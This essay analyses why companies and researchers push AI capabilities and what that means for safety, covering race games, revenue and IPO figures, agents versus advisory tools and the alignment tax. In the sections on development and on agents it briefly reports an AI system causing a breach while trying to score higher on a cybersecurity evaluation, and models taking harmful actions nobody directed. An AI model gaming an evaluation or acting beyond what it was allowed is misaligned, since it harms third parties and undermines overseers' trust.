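# Incentives to increase AI capabilities and what they mean for safety

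## The argument that incentives make AI development less safe

Companies compete to make their AI systems more capable, and governments and researchers have their own reasons to want this too. More capable systems can also do more damage, whether by accident, through misuse or because their operators lose control of them. People in AI policy have long worried that competition leads developers to take less care than they themselves would like. The argument for this is based on incentives, meaning the gains and losses a developer can expect from each course of action, and it doesn't assume that anyone is reckless or ill-intentioned.

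Suppose a company has finished training a new model and could release it this week. Its testers want two more months to check whether the model would help an intruder break into a hospital's computers. A rival is about to release a model that is about equally capable. If the company waits, some customers will sign with the rival, and some of those won't come back.

The new model is more capable than the last one. An AI system's capability is what it can do, measured by the tasks it completes and how reliably it completes them. The two months count as safety effort, which is whatever a developer gives up to make a harmful outcome less likely, including money, computing power and product features. The company's private return is what it gains from the more capable model. If the model helps an intruder, the hospital's patients suffer much of the harm, though they never bought anything from the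 company and had no say in the release. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides to act. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as its buyer.

### The four premises

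Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers and researchers gain a great deal from raising capabilities.
2. Safety costs them speed, performance or money.
3. Much of the possible harm falls on others.
4. Rivalry punishes whoever holds back alone.

Therefore development goes faster, and with less precaution, than the developers themselves would jointly choose.

The standard of comparison in this conclusion is what developers would choose together, which may still fall short of what would be best for everyone. Companies that agreed on a common standard could still ignore some of the harm to outsiders, and so could a single company with no rivals. Rivalry that doesn't harm outsiders often benefits the public. Askell and colleagues give the example of price wars, which hurt the companies that fight them and mostly help their customers. The case for concern about AI is strongest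 where rivalry and harm to outsiders occur together.

Each premise could turn out to be false, or true only to a small degree.

The premise about gains would be false if customers were content with last year's model, or if rivals copied each advance so fast that nobody earned back its cost. Speed also matters only if being early is an advantage, and it may not be. A company that enters late can free-ride on the leader's research, and it knows more about what buyers want and what regulators will demand. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers may well be better placed, and they present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They do not assume that the competition ends, since companies that compete for a lead year after year also have a reason to hurry.

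Making AI safer costs developers money unless buyers pay enough extra to cover it. Besides paying testers, a developer may have to make its product less useful or give up sales. For example, a speed limit makes a self-driving car safer but slower, and a company that refuses to build a certain facial recognition system loses the sale. Most buyers cannot inspect an AI system, just as airline passengers cannot inspect an aircraft's software, and developers themselves have trouble measuring how safe a model is. If buyers could see how dangerous each product was, they would pay less for the dangerous ones, and developers would recover at least some of what they spent on safety.

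Liability law could defeat the premise that developers have too little reason to prevent harm to others. A developer that had to pay for every injury its model caused would have much the same reason to prevent injuries as the victims do. But a company cannot pay out more than it and its insurers have, so no law could make it pay for all of a very large disaster. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, also have no single responsible party to sue. However, a catastrophe large enough to reach the developer's own staff and customers would also harm the developer, though the developer may still give that risk too little weight.

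Developers would no longer be at a disadvantage for showing restraint if one rule bound all the competitors, or if the leader were so far ahead that losing two months made no difference. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not compete by cutting corners on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure penalize drug companies for safety failures, which raises the minimum safety standard needed to compete. If they are right, whether the rivalry premise holds depends on institutions that people can build, and in 2019 they found few such institutions aimed at AI.

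### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the argument more precise. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched shops would sit alone. A game can therefore have several equilibria, and the players may not end up in a good one.

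Suppose companies A and B each choose between waiting for the tests and releasing now. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases now | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If only one of two companies releases its product, it takes the whole market, worth 4. If both release, they split that market and earn 2 each. If both wait, each earns 3, because customers pay more for tested products. Only the order of these numbers matters here. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the same numbers to set out the case for a race between states, then rejects that case.

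If B waits, A earns 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 2 by releasing and nothing by waiting. Releasing is better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B, so both release and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor offers two suspects in separate cells a deal that makes confessing the better choice for each, although both would prefer that neither confess. Journalists now apply the label to AI companies, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

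Now suppose the courts make each company pay for the harm its untested model does, and the expected bill is 2 for a company that serves the whole market and 1 for one that serves half. A company that releases alone then earns 4 − 2 = 2, and when both release, each earns 2 − 1 = 1.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A releases now | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by waiting if B waits (3 versus 2), but still does better by releasing if B releases (1 versus 0). Changing only who pays for an accident has turned the game into a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate if and only if the other does. The name comes from a fable that goes back to Rousseau, in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both companies waiting and both releasing are Nash equilibria, though each company prefers the one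 in which they wait.

Which equilibrium they reach depends on trust, and Askell and colleagues show how to calculate how much trust they need. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B waiting. Waiting earns A 3*p* on average, and releasing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Waiting is therefore better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which happens when A thinks B is more likely than not to wait. In the prisoner's dilemma, waiting would be better only if 3*p* were greater than 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which would take a probability above 2, so no amount of trust is enough.

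The two games need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma that the companies play once, A would do better by releasing even if it had proof that B would wait, because releasing would earn it 4. The payoffs have to change, through fines, liability or customers who refuse untested products. In a stag hunt the payoffs can stay the same, but A needs assurance that B will stop too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly distinguish verification, which lets each side check what the other is doing, from enforcement, which raises the penalty for breaking an agreement. Strong enough enforcement makes trust unnecessary. If a company that released early had to pay 6 when it won the whole market and 3 when it won half, it would lose money whatever its rival did. Some of the calls for a slowdown in 2026 look like attempts to obtain assurance. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry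 coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) describes one company's proposal for a coordinated way to pause, and Fortune (2026) describes a statement in which more than 1,200 employees of AI labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down.

A race can threaten both sides with disaster and still be a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, to account for catastrophic risks. Each side still does better by racing, getting 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. The game becomes a stag hunt only if the payoff from racing alone falls below the 3 that each side gets when both hold back. The paper lowers the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, on the ground that a lead in AI may not bring dominance over everyone else, which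 only makes the two payoffs equal.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, carries so much danger of war and of losing control of the AI that each state would rather hold back, provided the other does. They assign a payoff of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a race that both join and 0 to holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above one in nine. This is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

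The weak point is that the payoffs in these games reflect what the players believe and want, so a government convinced that defeat by a rival would be as bad as a catastrophe could face a prisoner's dilemma given the same facts. Roussel and colleagues make the perceived cost of losing control the key variable in their model, one of several formal models of AI races, and the game changes as that cost rises. They also find an asymmetric case that neither table captures, in which the leader prefers to pause but the laggard keeps racing because it sees its only chance to overtake. Reassuring the leader would not help in that case, because the laggard does intend to race.

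### Development, deployment and prediction

The incentive to deploy a model is separate from the incentive to develop it. Deployment brings in paying customers. Development can benefit a company even if it never sells the model, for instance when it uses the model to help build the next one. Restraint takes separate forms too, and Askell and colleagues list both willingness to delay a release and willingness to abandon a research project that fails a high bar of safety. A company that holds back a model for two months may well spend that time training its successor, so a rule about release can leave the pace of development unchanged. Harm can also arise before release. Axios reports that a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, led OpenAI to pause training in 2026. The breach resulted from an AI system's attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

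The value of a delay depends partly on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a steady hazard of 1 per cent a month, the chance of a disaster within a year is about 11 per cent. Testing that halved the hazard would lower that chance to about 6 per cent.

Finally, incentives alone do not predict what people will do. A payoff table shows which outcomes are stable for players who pursue those payoffs, but people sometimes act against their incentives or care about things the table leaves out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row in 1950, and the players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, replied that a hundred linked rounds are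 a different game from a single one. His point is relevant to AI companies, which compete again with every new model and can respond in kind to a rival's restraint or haste.

Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers in order to study a bad case, though they say they do not find this assumption plausible. They also warn that it can be self-fulfilling, since a manager who expects every rival to cut corners has a reason to do so first. Companies can also spend less on safety than a pure profit-seeker would, because their managers misjudge the danger.

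## Why companies and researchers seek more capable systems

The argument's first premise is that developers and researchers gain a great deal from raising capabilities. For companies the gain is mostly money, and the evidence about it improved a lot in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish previously private accounts before it began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has so far filed its prospectus only confidentially, so most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic.

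### Revenue and capability

AI companies usually report their sales as a run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year. This projection can be well above the revenue a company has booked.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion (finance chief) | about $9 billion (company statement) |
| April 2026 | | over $30 billion (company statement) |
| May 2026 | | over $47 billion (company statement) |
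| August 2026 | over $40 billion (unnamed sources) | |
| September 2026 | about $50 billion (press report) | |
| End of October 2026 | | about $81 billion (stock-market filing) |

Anthropic's figures all come from the company. Its April statement appears in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*, and the October figure comes from its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). For OpenAI, only the figure for the end of 2025 comes from a named executive. The August figure comes from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*, which also warns that the two companies may calculate their run rates differently.

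In late September several outlets mistakenly put OpenAI's annualized revenue at almost $70 billion, including PYMNTS in *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources quoted by Axios. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, OpenAI had told investors that revenue was up 70 per cent, and the estimate came from applying that growth to August's figure of $40 billion. But the 70 per cent was growth since the start of July, and the August figure already included about half of it. A press report quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog put growth at 35 per cent by August, which implies annualized revenue of about $30 billion at the start of July. Adding 70 per cent gives $51 billion.

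Revenue at both companies grew as their models improved, but the companies were also adding products, sales staff and computing power, so the growth alone does not show that customers were paying for capability. The timing is more informative. In the report Willison quotes, OpenAI had a slow start to the year until it launched GPT-5.6 in July. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, attributes the slowdown largely to a period when users disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions complaints about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Astra reached customers only in September, so it can't explain much of a quarter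 that began in July. Still, if he is broadly right, a company can improve its models and lose ground because customers compare them with what rivals offer at the time.

Anthropic also disclosed that model versions released in the six months to 30 September brought in over 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue. Azhar (2026) concludes from this, in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, that new models seem to be the key to growth. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because many customers routinely move to a new version when the price is similar, and they might have kept paying for the old one if there had been nothing better. Customers also don't always choose the most capable model. Willison cites billing data from the payments company Ramp that suggest the high price of Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had made it less popular than others in the range.

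Existing customers have nonetheless increased their spending unusually fast. According to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*, a newsletter for finance executives, Anthropic's net revenue retention was 900 per cent, which means that customers from a year earlier were now spending nine times as much. That growth seems unlikely to have happened with the models of 2025, which could do far less of the customers' work. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic believes its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced and capable models. This warning is consistent with the sales figures, although companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus.

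### How long a lead lasts

A developer with the best model can charge more for it, though not for long. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the top-ranked model kept its place for a median of about seven weeks. If the company in the earlier example tests its model for another two months, it could therefore use up the whole period in which the model would have led. A commercial lead may last longer than first place in a ranking, since few businesses change suppliers every seven weeks.

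The price of a given level of capability also falls quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of reaching the same score on a test fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates a fall of only 5 to 10-fold a year. The difference matters to a company deciding how long it can wait. At a steady rate, the price would fall about 7-fold in six months by Epoch AI's median, but only about 2 to 3-fold by MIT FutureTech's estimate.

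| Estimate | Fall in a year | Fall in six months | Share of the price lost in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median | 50-fold | about 7-fold | 86% |
| MIT FutureTech, high | 10-fold | about 3-fold | 68% |
| MIT FutureTech, low | 5-fold | about 2-fold | 55% |

Epoch's median implies that a company selling the same model for half a year would have to cut its price to about a seventh of the original to stay competitive. MIT's estimates imply that it could still charge between a third and a half of the original price. A more recent figure supports MIT's slower rate. The investment research firm Morningstar calculated that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News. That is a 34-fold fall, or about sixfold a year.

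Profits are under less pressure than falling prices suggest, because costs are falling too. OnlyCFO calculates that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure per dollar of revenue fell 81 per cent between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Customers also still pay extra for better models. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to many AI models, open models (which anyone can download and run) processed more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April. Yet Hürriyet Daily News reports that Anthropic, whose models are not open, received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Its customers were therefore paying roughly twice as much per unit of text as everyone else, or more. They may have paid some of that premium for reliability or familiarity rather than capability.

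Rivals find it easier to catch up than to lead. Open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Hürriyet Daily News. Some competitors learn directly from the leader's products. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic attributes 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue, or about $2 billion of its nine-month revenue of $33 billion, to customers who were breaking its terms of service. That group probably includes other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers.

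Rapid imitation can both strengthen and weaken the incentive to build more capable models. A company that stops improving its models soon has nothing to sell that its competitors don't also offer, so it has a reason to start on the next model immediately. But each new model also has less time to earn back its development cost. If a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns an extra $1 billion a month while it leads, a twelve-month lead brings in $12 billion and covers the cost, but a four-month lead brings in only $4 billion. Shorter leads therefore push companies to move faster only while each new model still earns more than it costs.

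### Spending commitments and the stock market

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77 per cent on the year before, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and argues that AI developers will have to outpace competitors to profit from that spending.

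Contracts for future computing power give a company a reason not to postpone releasing a model, even if it ignores money already spent, as economists recommend. The company has to pay for the computers whether or not it has anything to sell. Suppose a developer expects to earn $100 from serving a new model and to pay $60 for the computers. If it can cancel the computers, postponing the release costs it $40. If it has to pay for them anyway, postponing costs it the full $100. It could put the idle computers to another use, most obviously training the next model, which raises capabilities further.

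Anthropic had commitments of about $895 billion at the end of September, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. About $70 billion of this falls due within twelve months (Anews, *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut*, 2026), not far below the company's run rate of $81 billion. EconoTimes reports that roughly half the total falls due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year.

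Not all of this is binding. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, point out that from 2027 Anthropic can end a large contract with SpaceX at 90 days' notice, whereas a $110 billion contract with Amazon runs until 2036. Hürriyet Daily News puts the firm commitments made since late 2025 at $417 billion or more. Even counting only these, Anthropic is exposed, because many of its customers have no long-term contracts and could switch to a rival with a better model at any time, while Anthropic's bills would stay the same.

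Stock-market listings add to the pressure, at least in principle. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), and by the end of the first day it was worth about $2 trillion, or about 25 times its run rate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* gives a revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, so investors were paying about ten times the revenue the company hopes to have in two years. Shares bought at that price will probably fall if the company grows at only an ordinary pace. Mills argues that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to release better and better models to justify such valuations.

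Anthropic's legal structure protects its managers from some of this pressure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders could not replace the board to get faster releases. On the day of the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

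These protections cover votes, but a company that needs more capital or pays its staff partly in shares still has reason to care about its share price. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it expects the industry to act together. He adds that the business plan depends on using AI to speed up AI research, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

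### Why autonomous systems are worth more than advisers

The commercial incentive affects what kind of AI companies build as well as how capable it is. In the 2010s, some writers on AI safety hoped that developers would stop at "tool AI", systems that answer questions or recommend actions but leave every decision to a person. An agent takes the actions itself. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools because they are more useful and easier to make intelligent.

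His economic argument is that a person who has to approve each step slows everything down. Suppose a job takes 60 steps, the system needs one minute for each, and a person needs ten minutes to check and carry out each recommendation. The job takes eleven hours if the system only advises and one hour if it acts on its own. If the developer makes the system twice as fast, the agent finishes in half an hour, but the job with the adviser still takes ten and a half hours. Waiting for a person wastes most of the benefit of a better system, so the companies that spend the most on improving their models have the most to gain from removing the wait.

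His other argument is that autonomy helps a system learn. A system that can act can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth doing, while one that only answers questions is limited to what its users supply. On this view, autonomy is one way developers raise capability, so a developer that gives it up for safety will also have a less intelligent system.

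The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examined the same incentives in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He focused on systems that combine advanced capability with planning toward objectives and an understanding of how gaining power would help them. Such systems would be useful because much of the work people want done seems to benefit from planning and knowledge of the wider world. The most efficient training methods may also produce them, or planning may emerge unintentionally in sufficiently sophisticated systems. However, he also considered that many specialized systems might do the same work together without any one of them planning the whole. His personal estimate, made without sales figures, was an 80 per cent chance of strong incentives to build these planning systems, assuming that building them becomes possible by 2070.

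So far, sales figures suggest that agents are increasing AI companies' revenue. Financial Express reports that demand for AI coding software, particularly OpenAI's coding agent Codex, helped drive OpenAI's growth in the summer of 2026. According to Anews, Anthropic's revenue from customers who pay by usage rose by $24.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while its subscription revenue rose by $6.5 billion. An agent that works for hours processes far more text than a person typing questions, so growth in agents should appear mainly in usage-based revenue. But the accounts don't separate agents from other uses, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the $24.2 billion increase came from agents.

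The same demand can lead companies to deploy agents that nobody has properly checked. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing does, but verification depends on human time and expertise, so its cost hardly falls. They observe that the first widely used AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, did work that a person can check in seconds. Longer and more consequential tasks take much more checking, and in a growing number of cases automation is cheap but verification costs more than anyone will pay. A company that deploys an agent in such a case keeps the gain, while others bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality.

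The paper is a theoretical model, and its conclusion depends on how much of the damage the deploying company can pass on to others. A company whose agent deletes its own customer records has a strong reason to check the next agent. Catalini and colleagues expect verification to become a competitive advantage for companies that can guarantee their results. The concern applies mainly to damage that is slow to appear or that falls on others. Anthropic has experience of the second kind. It tells investors in its prospectus that its models have behaved in unintended ways, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed", Mint reports.

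### Whether the profits will last

AI companies will keep their revenue only if their customers find the product worth the money, and there is reason to doubt that many do. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 37 per cent of firms reported any effect of AI on their profits before interest and tax, the same share as a year earlier, even though use was spreading. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, the share that were scaling up agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent. OnlyCFO similarly complains that AI has quickly become one of the largest expenses at many companies, and that most of them may have no matching growth in revenue.

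The flat 37 per cent does not necessarily mean that AI is unprofitable. The survey counts firms, so it would miss a firm whose gain grew from small to large. Benefits may also take time to reach a company's profits, particularly if it has to reorganize work first. But the finding weakens the claim that customers already have proof of a return. Much of the current spending is probably speculative, and managers can cut speculative spending much faster than spending on tools they depend on.

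Anthropic's accounts give some reason to doubt the other objection, that open models follow too closely for any developer to earn back its costs. The company had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), so sales of existing models paid for nearly all its operating costs, including research on new ones. Its net loss of $104 billion over nine months came mostly from notes convertible into shares, which it had to record at a higher value as its valuation rose.

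Anthropic's margins look better than those of an ordinary software company with the same costs would. Software firms can often sell a product for years after paying to develop it, whereas Anthropic has to replace its models every few months. OnlyCFO therefore suggests treating part of the research budget as a cost of current sales. Counting half of it, an arbitrary share, leaves a gross margin of about 55 per cent for the first half of the year. That is still a healthy business, provided prices do not fall faster than costs. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, Anthropic warns in its own filing that growth could slow sharply. It is unknown whether OpenAI covers its costs in the same way.

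Investors are paying for expected rather than present profit, and their expectations vary widely. The research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at $150 billion, according to Business Today, less than a tenth of what the market paid in November. In late October some investors cut their estimates from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, but less than a month later the company's market value was back at $2 trillion. For now, Anthropic does not depend on investors' confidence, because it had about $132 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, Muppidi and Hirsch report, and the listing brought in about $79 billion more.

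A fall in expected profits would weaken some incentives much more than others. Investors would stop paying for new data centres, which would delay or cancel the training runs that depend on them. Owners of existing data centres would still want to earn money from them, if necessary by selling better models at lower prices than their rivals. Expected profits seem high enough to sustain the incentive to build more capable systems for several years at the present pace of investment, but they are much less certain to support the spending increases that companies have planned.

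### What researchers gain

Individuals as well as companies have reasons to raise capabilities, some of which predate the commercial boom. Academic researchers advance by publishing papers that others cite. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues studied 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to learn which values the papers reflected. They read the papers line by line and marked each passage that justified the project or praised some feature of it.

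They identified 59 values. The most frequent included performance, efficiency, novelty and generalization, which is how well a method works on new data. Only 15 per cent of the papers explained how the project connected to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm.

The sample consists of papers that were already highly cited, so it shows what brings success better than it shows what ordinary research is like. The papers also date from 2008–09 and 2018–19, before NeurIPS began asking authors in 2020 about the broader impact of their work. Authors who don't mention harm are not necessarily indifferent to it, since someone writing about a faster training algorithm may have little specific to say. Even so, the pattern is easy to understand. A researcher who beats the best published score on a benchmark, a standard test that many groups use, can prove it in a table that reviewers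 check within minutes. It is much harder to prove that a rare failure has become less likely.

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) that about 2 per cent of AI research articles published from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. The estimate leaves out work that companies never publish. It also depends on how safety research is distinguished from capability research, since making a model follow instructions more reliably can count as either.

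Inside companies, money matters more than citations. AI developers compete for researchers as well as customers and capital, according to Business Standard, and they can afford to pay well. Mint reported that Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over twelve months. Each of its seven founders planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the listing, worth about $280 million at the final price, though they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent of their holdings.

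Employees usually receive shares or options that vest, or become theirs to keep, only after a period of service. Suppose a researcher's grant of Anthropic equity vests in equal parts over four years and is worth $4 million at the offering price. A researcher who left after two years would give up $2 million at that price, or nearly $2.7 million at the share price after the first day of trading.

One researcher's work barely moves the share price, so equity rewards employees for staying more than for any particular advance in capability. Because employees hold equity, almost all of them would lose money if the company paused for a year and its valuation fell, including the people whose job is to say when to pause. Shareholders would also lose money in a disaster, so equity gives employees some reason to be careful. But the loss from a pause would be immediate, while the disaster might never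 happen.

Some researchers pursue more capable systems out of curiosity rather than for money. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, was asked in 2015 why he continued research that he thought governments might misuse. He answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet" (Raffi Khatchadourian, *The Doomsday Invention*, *The New Yorker*, 2015). A tax or a change in liability law would do little to change this motive, but researchers who can find equally interesting problems in safety may work on those instead.

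Some people act against all these incentives. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his stock options vested. His job there and at OpenAI had been to raise capabilities. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on 8 September that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that his posts drew more than 100 million views. Business Standard reports that another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, left around the same time and said that AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

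Coxon's resignation cost him money, which is a reason to believe that he meant what he wrote, but it isn't evidence that he was right about the danger. Two departures are also weak evidence of how many of the colleagues who stayed share that view. Resignations may even strengthen the incentive within a company. If the most worried researchers are the first to leave, those who remain will on average be less inclined to object, and the company can hire replacements who knew about the warnings when they applied. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024 and has since given talks to staff at AI companies, told Mills that the people who stayed continually argue among themselves about whether they should stop.

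## What safety costs a developer, and when safety work raises capabilities

A company that earns this much from capable models loses some of that income whenever safety work delays a release or removes a feature. Researchers call this loss a safety tax or alignment tax. The argument's second premise is that the tax is large enough to matter to developers, which depends heavily on the kind of safety work. Training on human feedback, which began as safety research, has even made models easier to sell.

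### What the tax consists of

The EA Forum's reference entry *alignment tax* defines the term as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. An aligned system does what the people responsible for it intend. The early sources listed in the entry include a 2017 piece by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment would add, and a later talk by Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI. Christiano distinguished paying the tax from reducing it. Developers pay it when somebody persuades them to, or when they agree to bear the cost together. Reducing it means finding safety methods that add less cost, which a company can adopt without any agreement with its rivals.

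In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then one of the leaders of OpenAI's alignment team, divided the alignment tax into lost performance, development expenses and delay. He counted refusals of legitimate requests as lost performance. It is useful to count them separately, as refused business, because the company may already have the capability and could start selling it at any time.

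Delaying a model's release is expensive because prices fall fast. If the price of a given level of capability falls 5 to 10-fold a year, as MIT FutureTech estimates, a model held back for two months will sell for about a quarter to a third less than it would have at first. Part of the delay comes from work that later models can reuse, though. Leike recalled that OpenAI needed about nine months to align GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and could later produce a fairly good model in three because it reused data and code. He did not expect this time saving to carry over to much more capable models. People will struggle to judge the work of such models, so developers will need new methods.

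Lost performance can be converted into computing power. Suppose a safer model gives worse answers than the original, but catches up if it writes two answers and keeps the better one. Serving customers then takes twice as much computing, which is a tax of 100 per cent. If the model needs four attempts at one task in ten and a single attempt at the rest, it uses 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the original computing, a tax of 30 per cent. (The original post gave 40 per cent, and a reader of Leike corrected the sum.)

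Leike thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. He also pointed out that a company without competitors would still prefer to avoid the tax, because it would lose sales every day it delayed, as long as some customers were willing to pay for the unaligned model.

### InstructGPT, an early measurement

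OpenAI measured the alignment tax on a large language model in 2022. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. This last stage is reinforcement learning, so the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

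At first the training damaged other abilities. The table shows how the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored when each prompt included a few worked examples. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between rows.

| Test | GPT-3 | Human feedback alone | Human feedback with original data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
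| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

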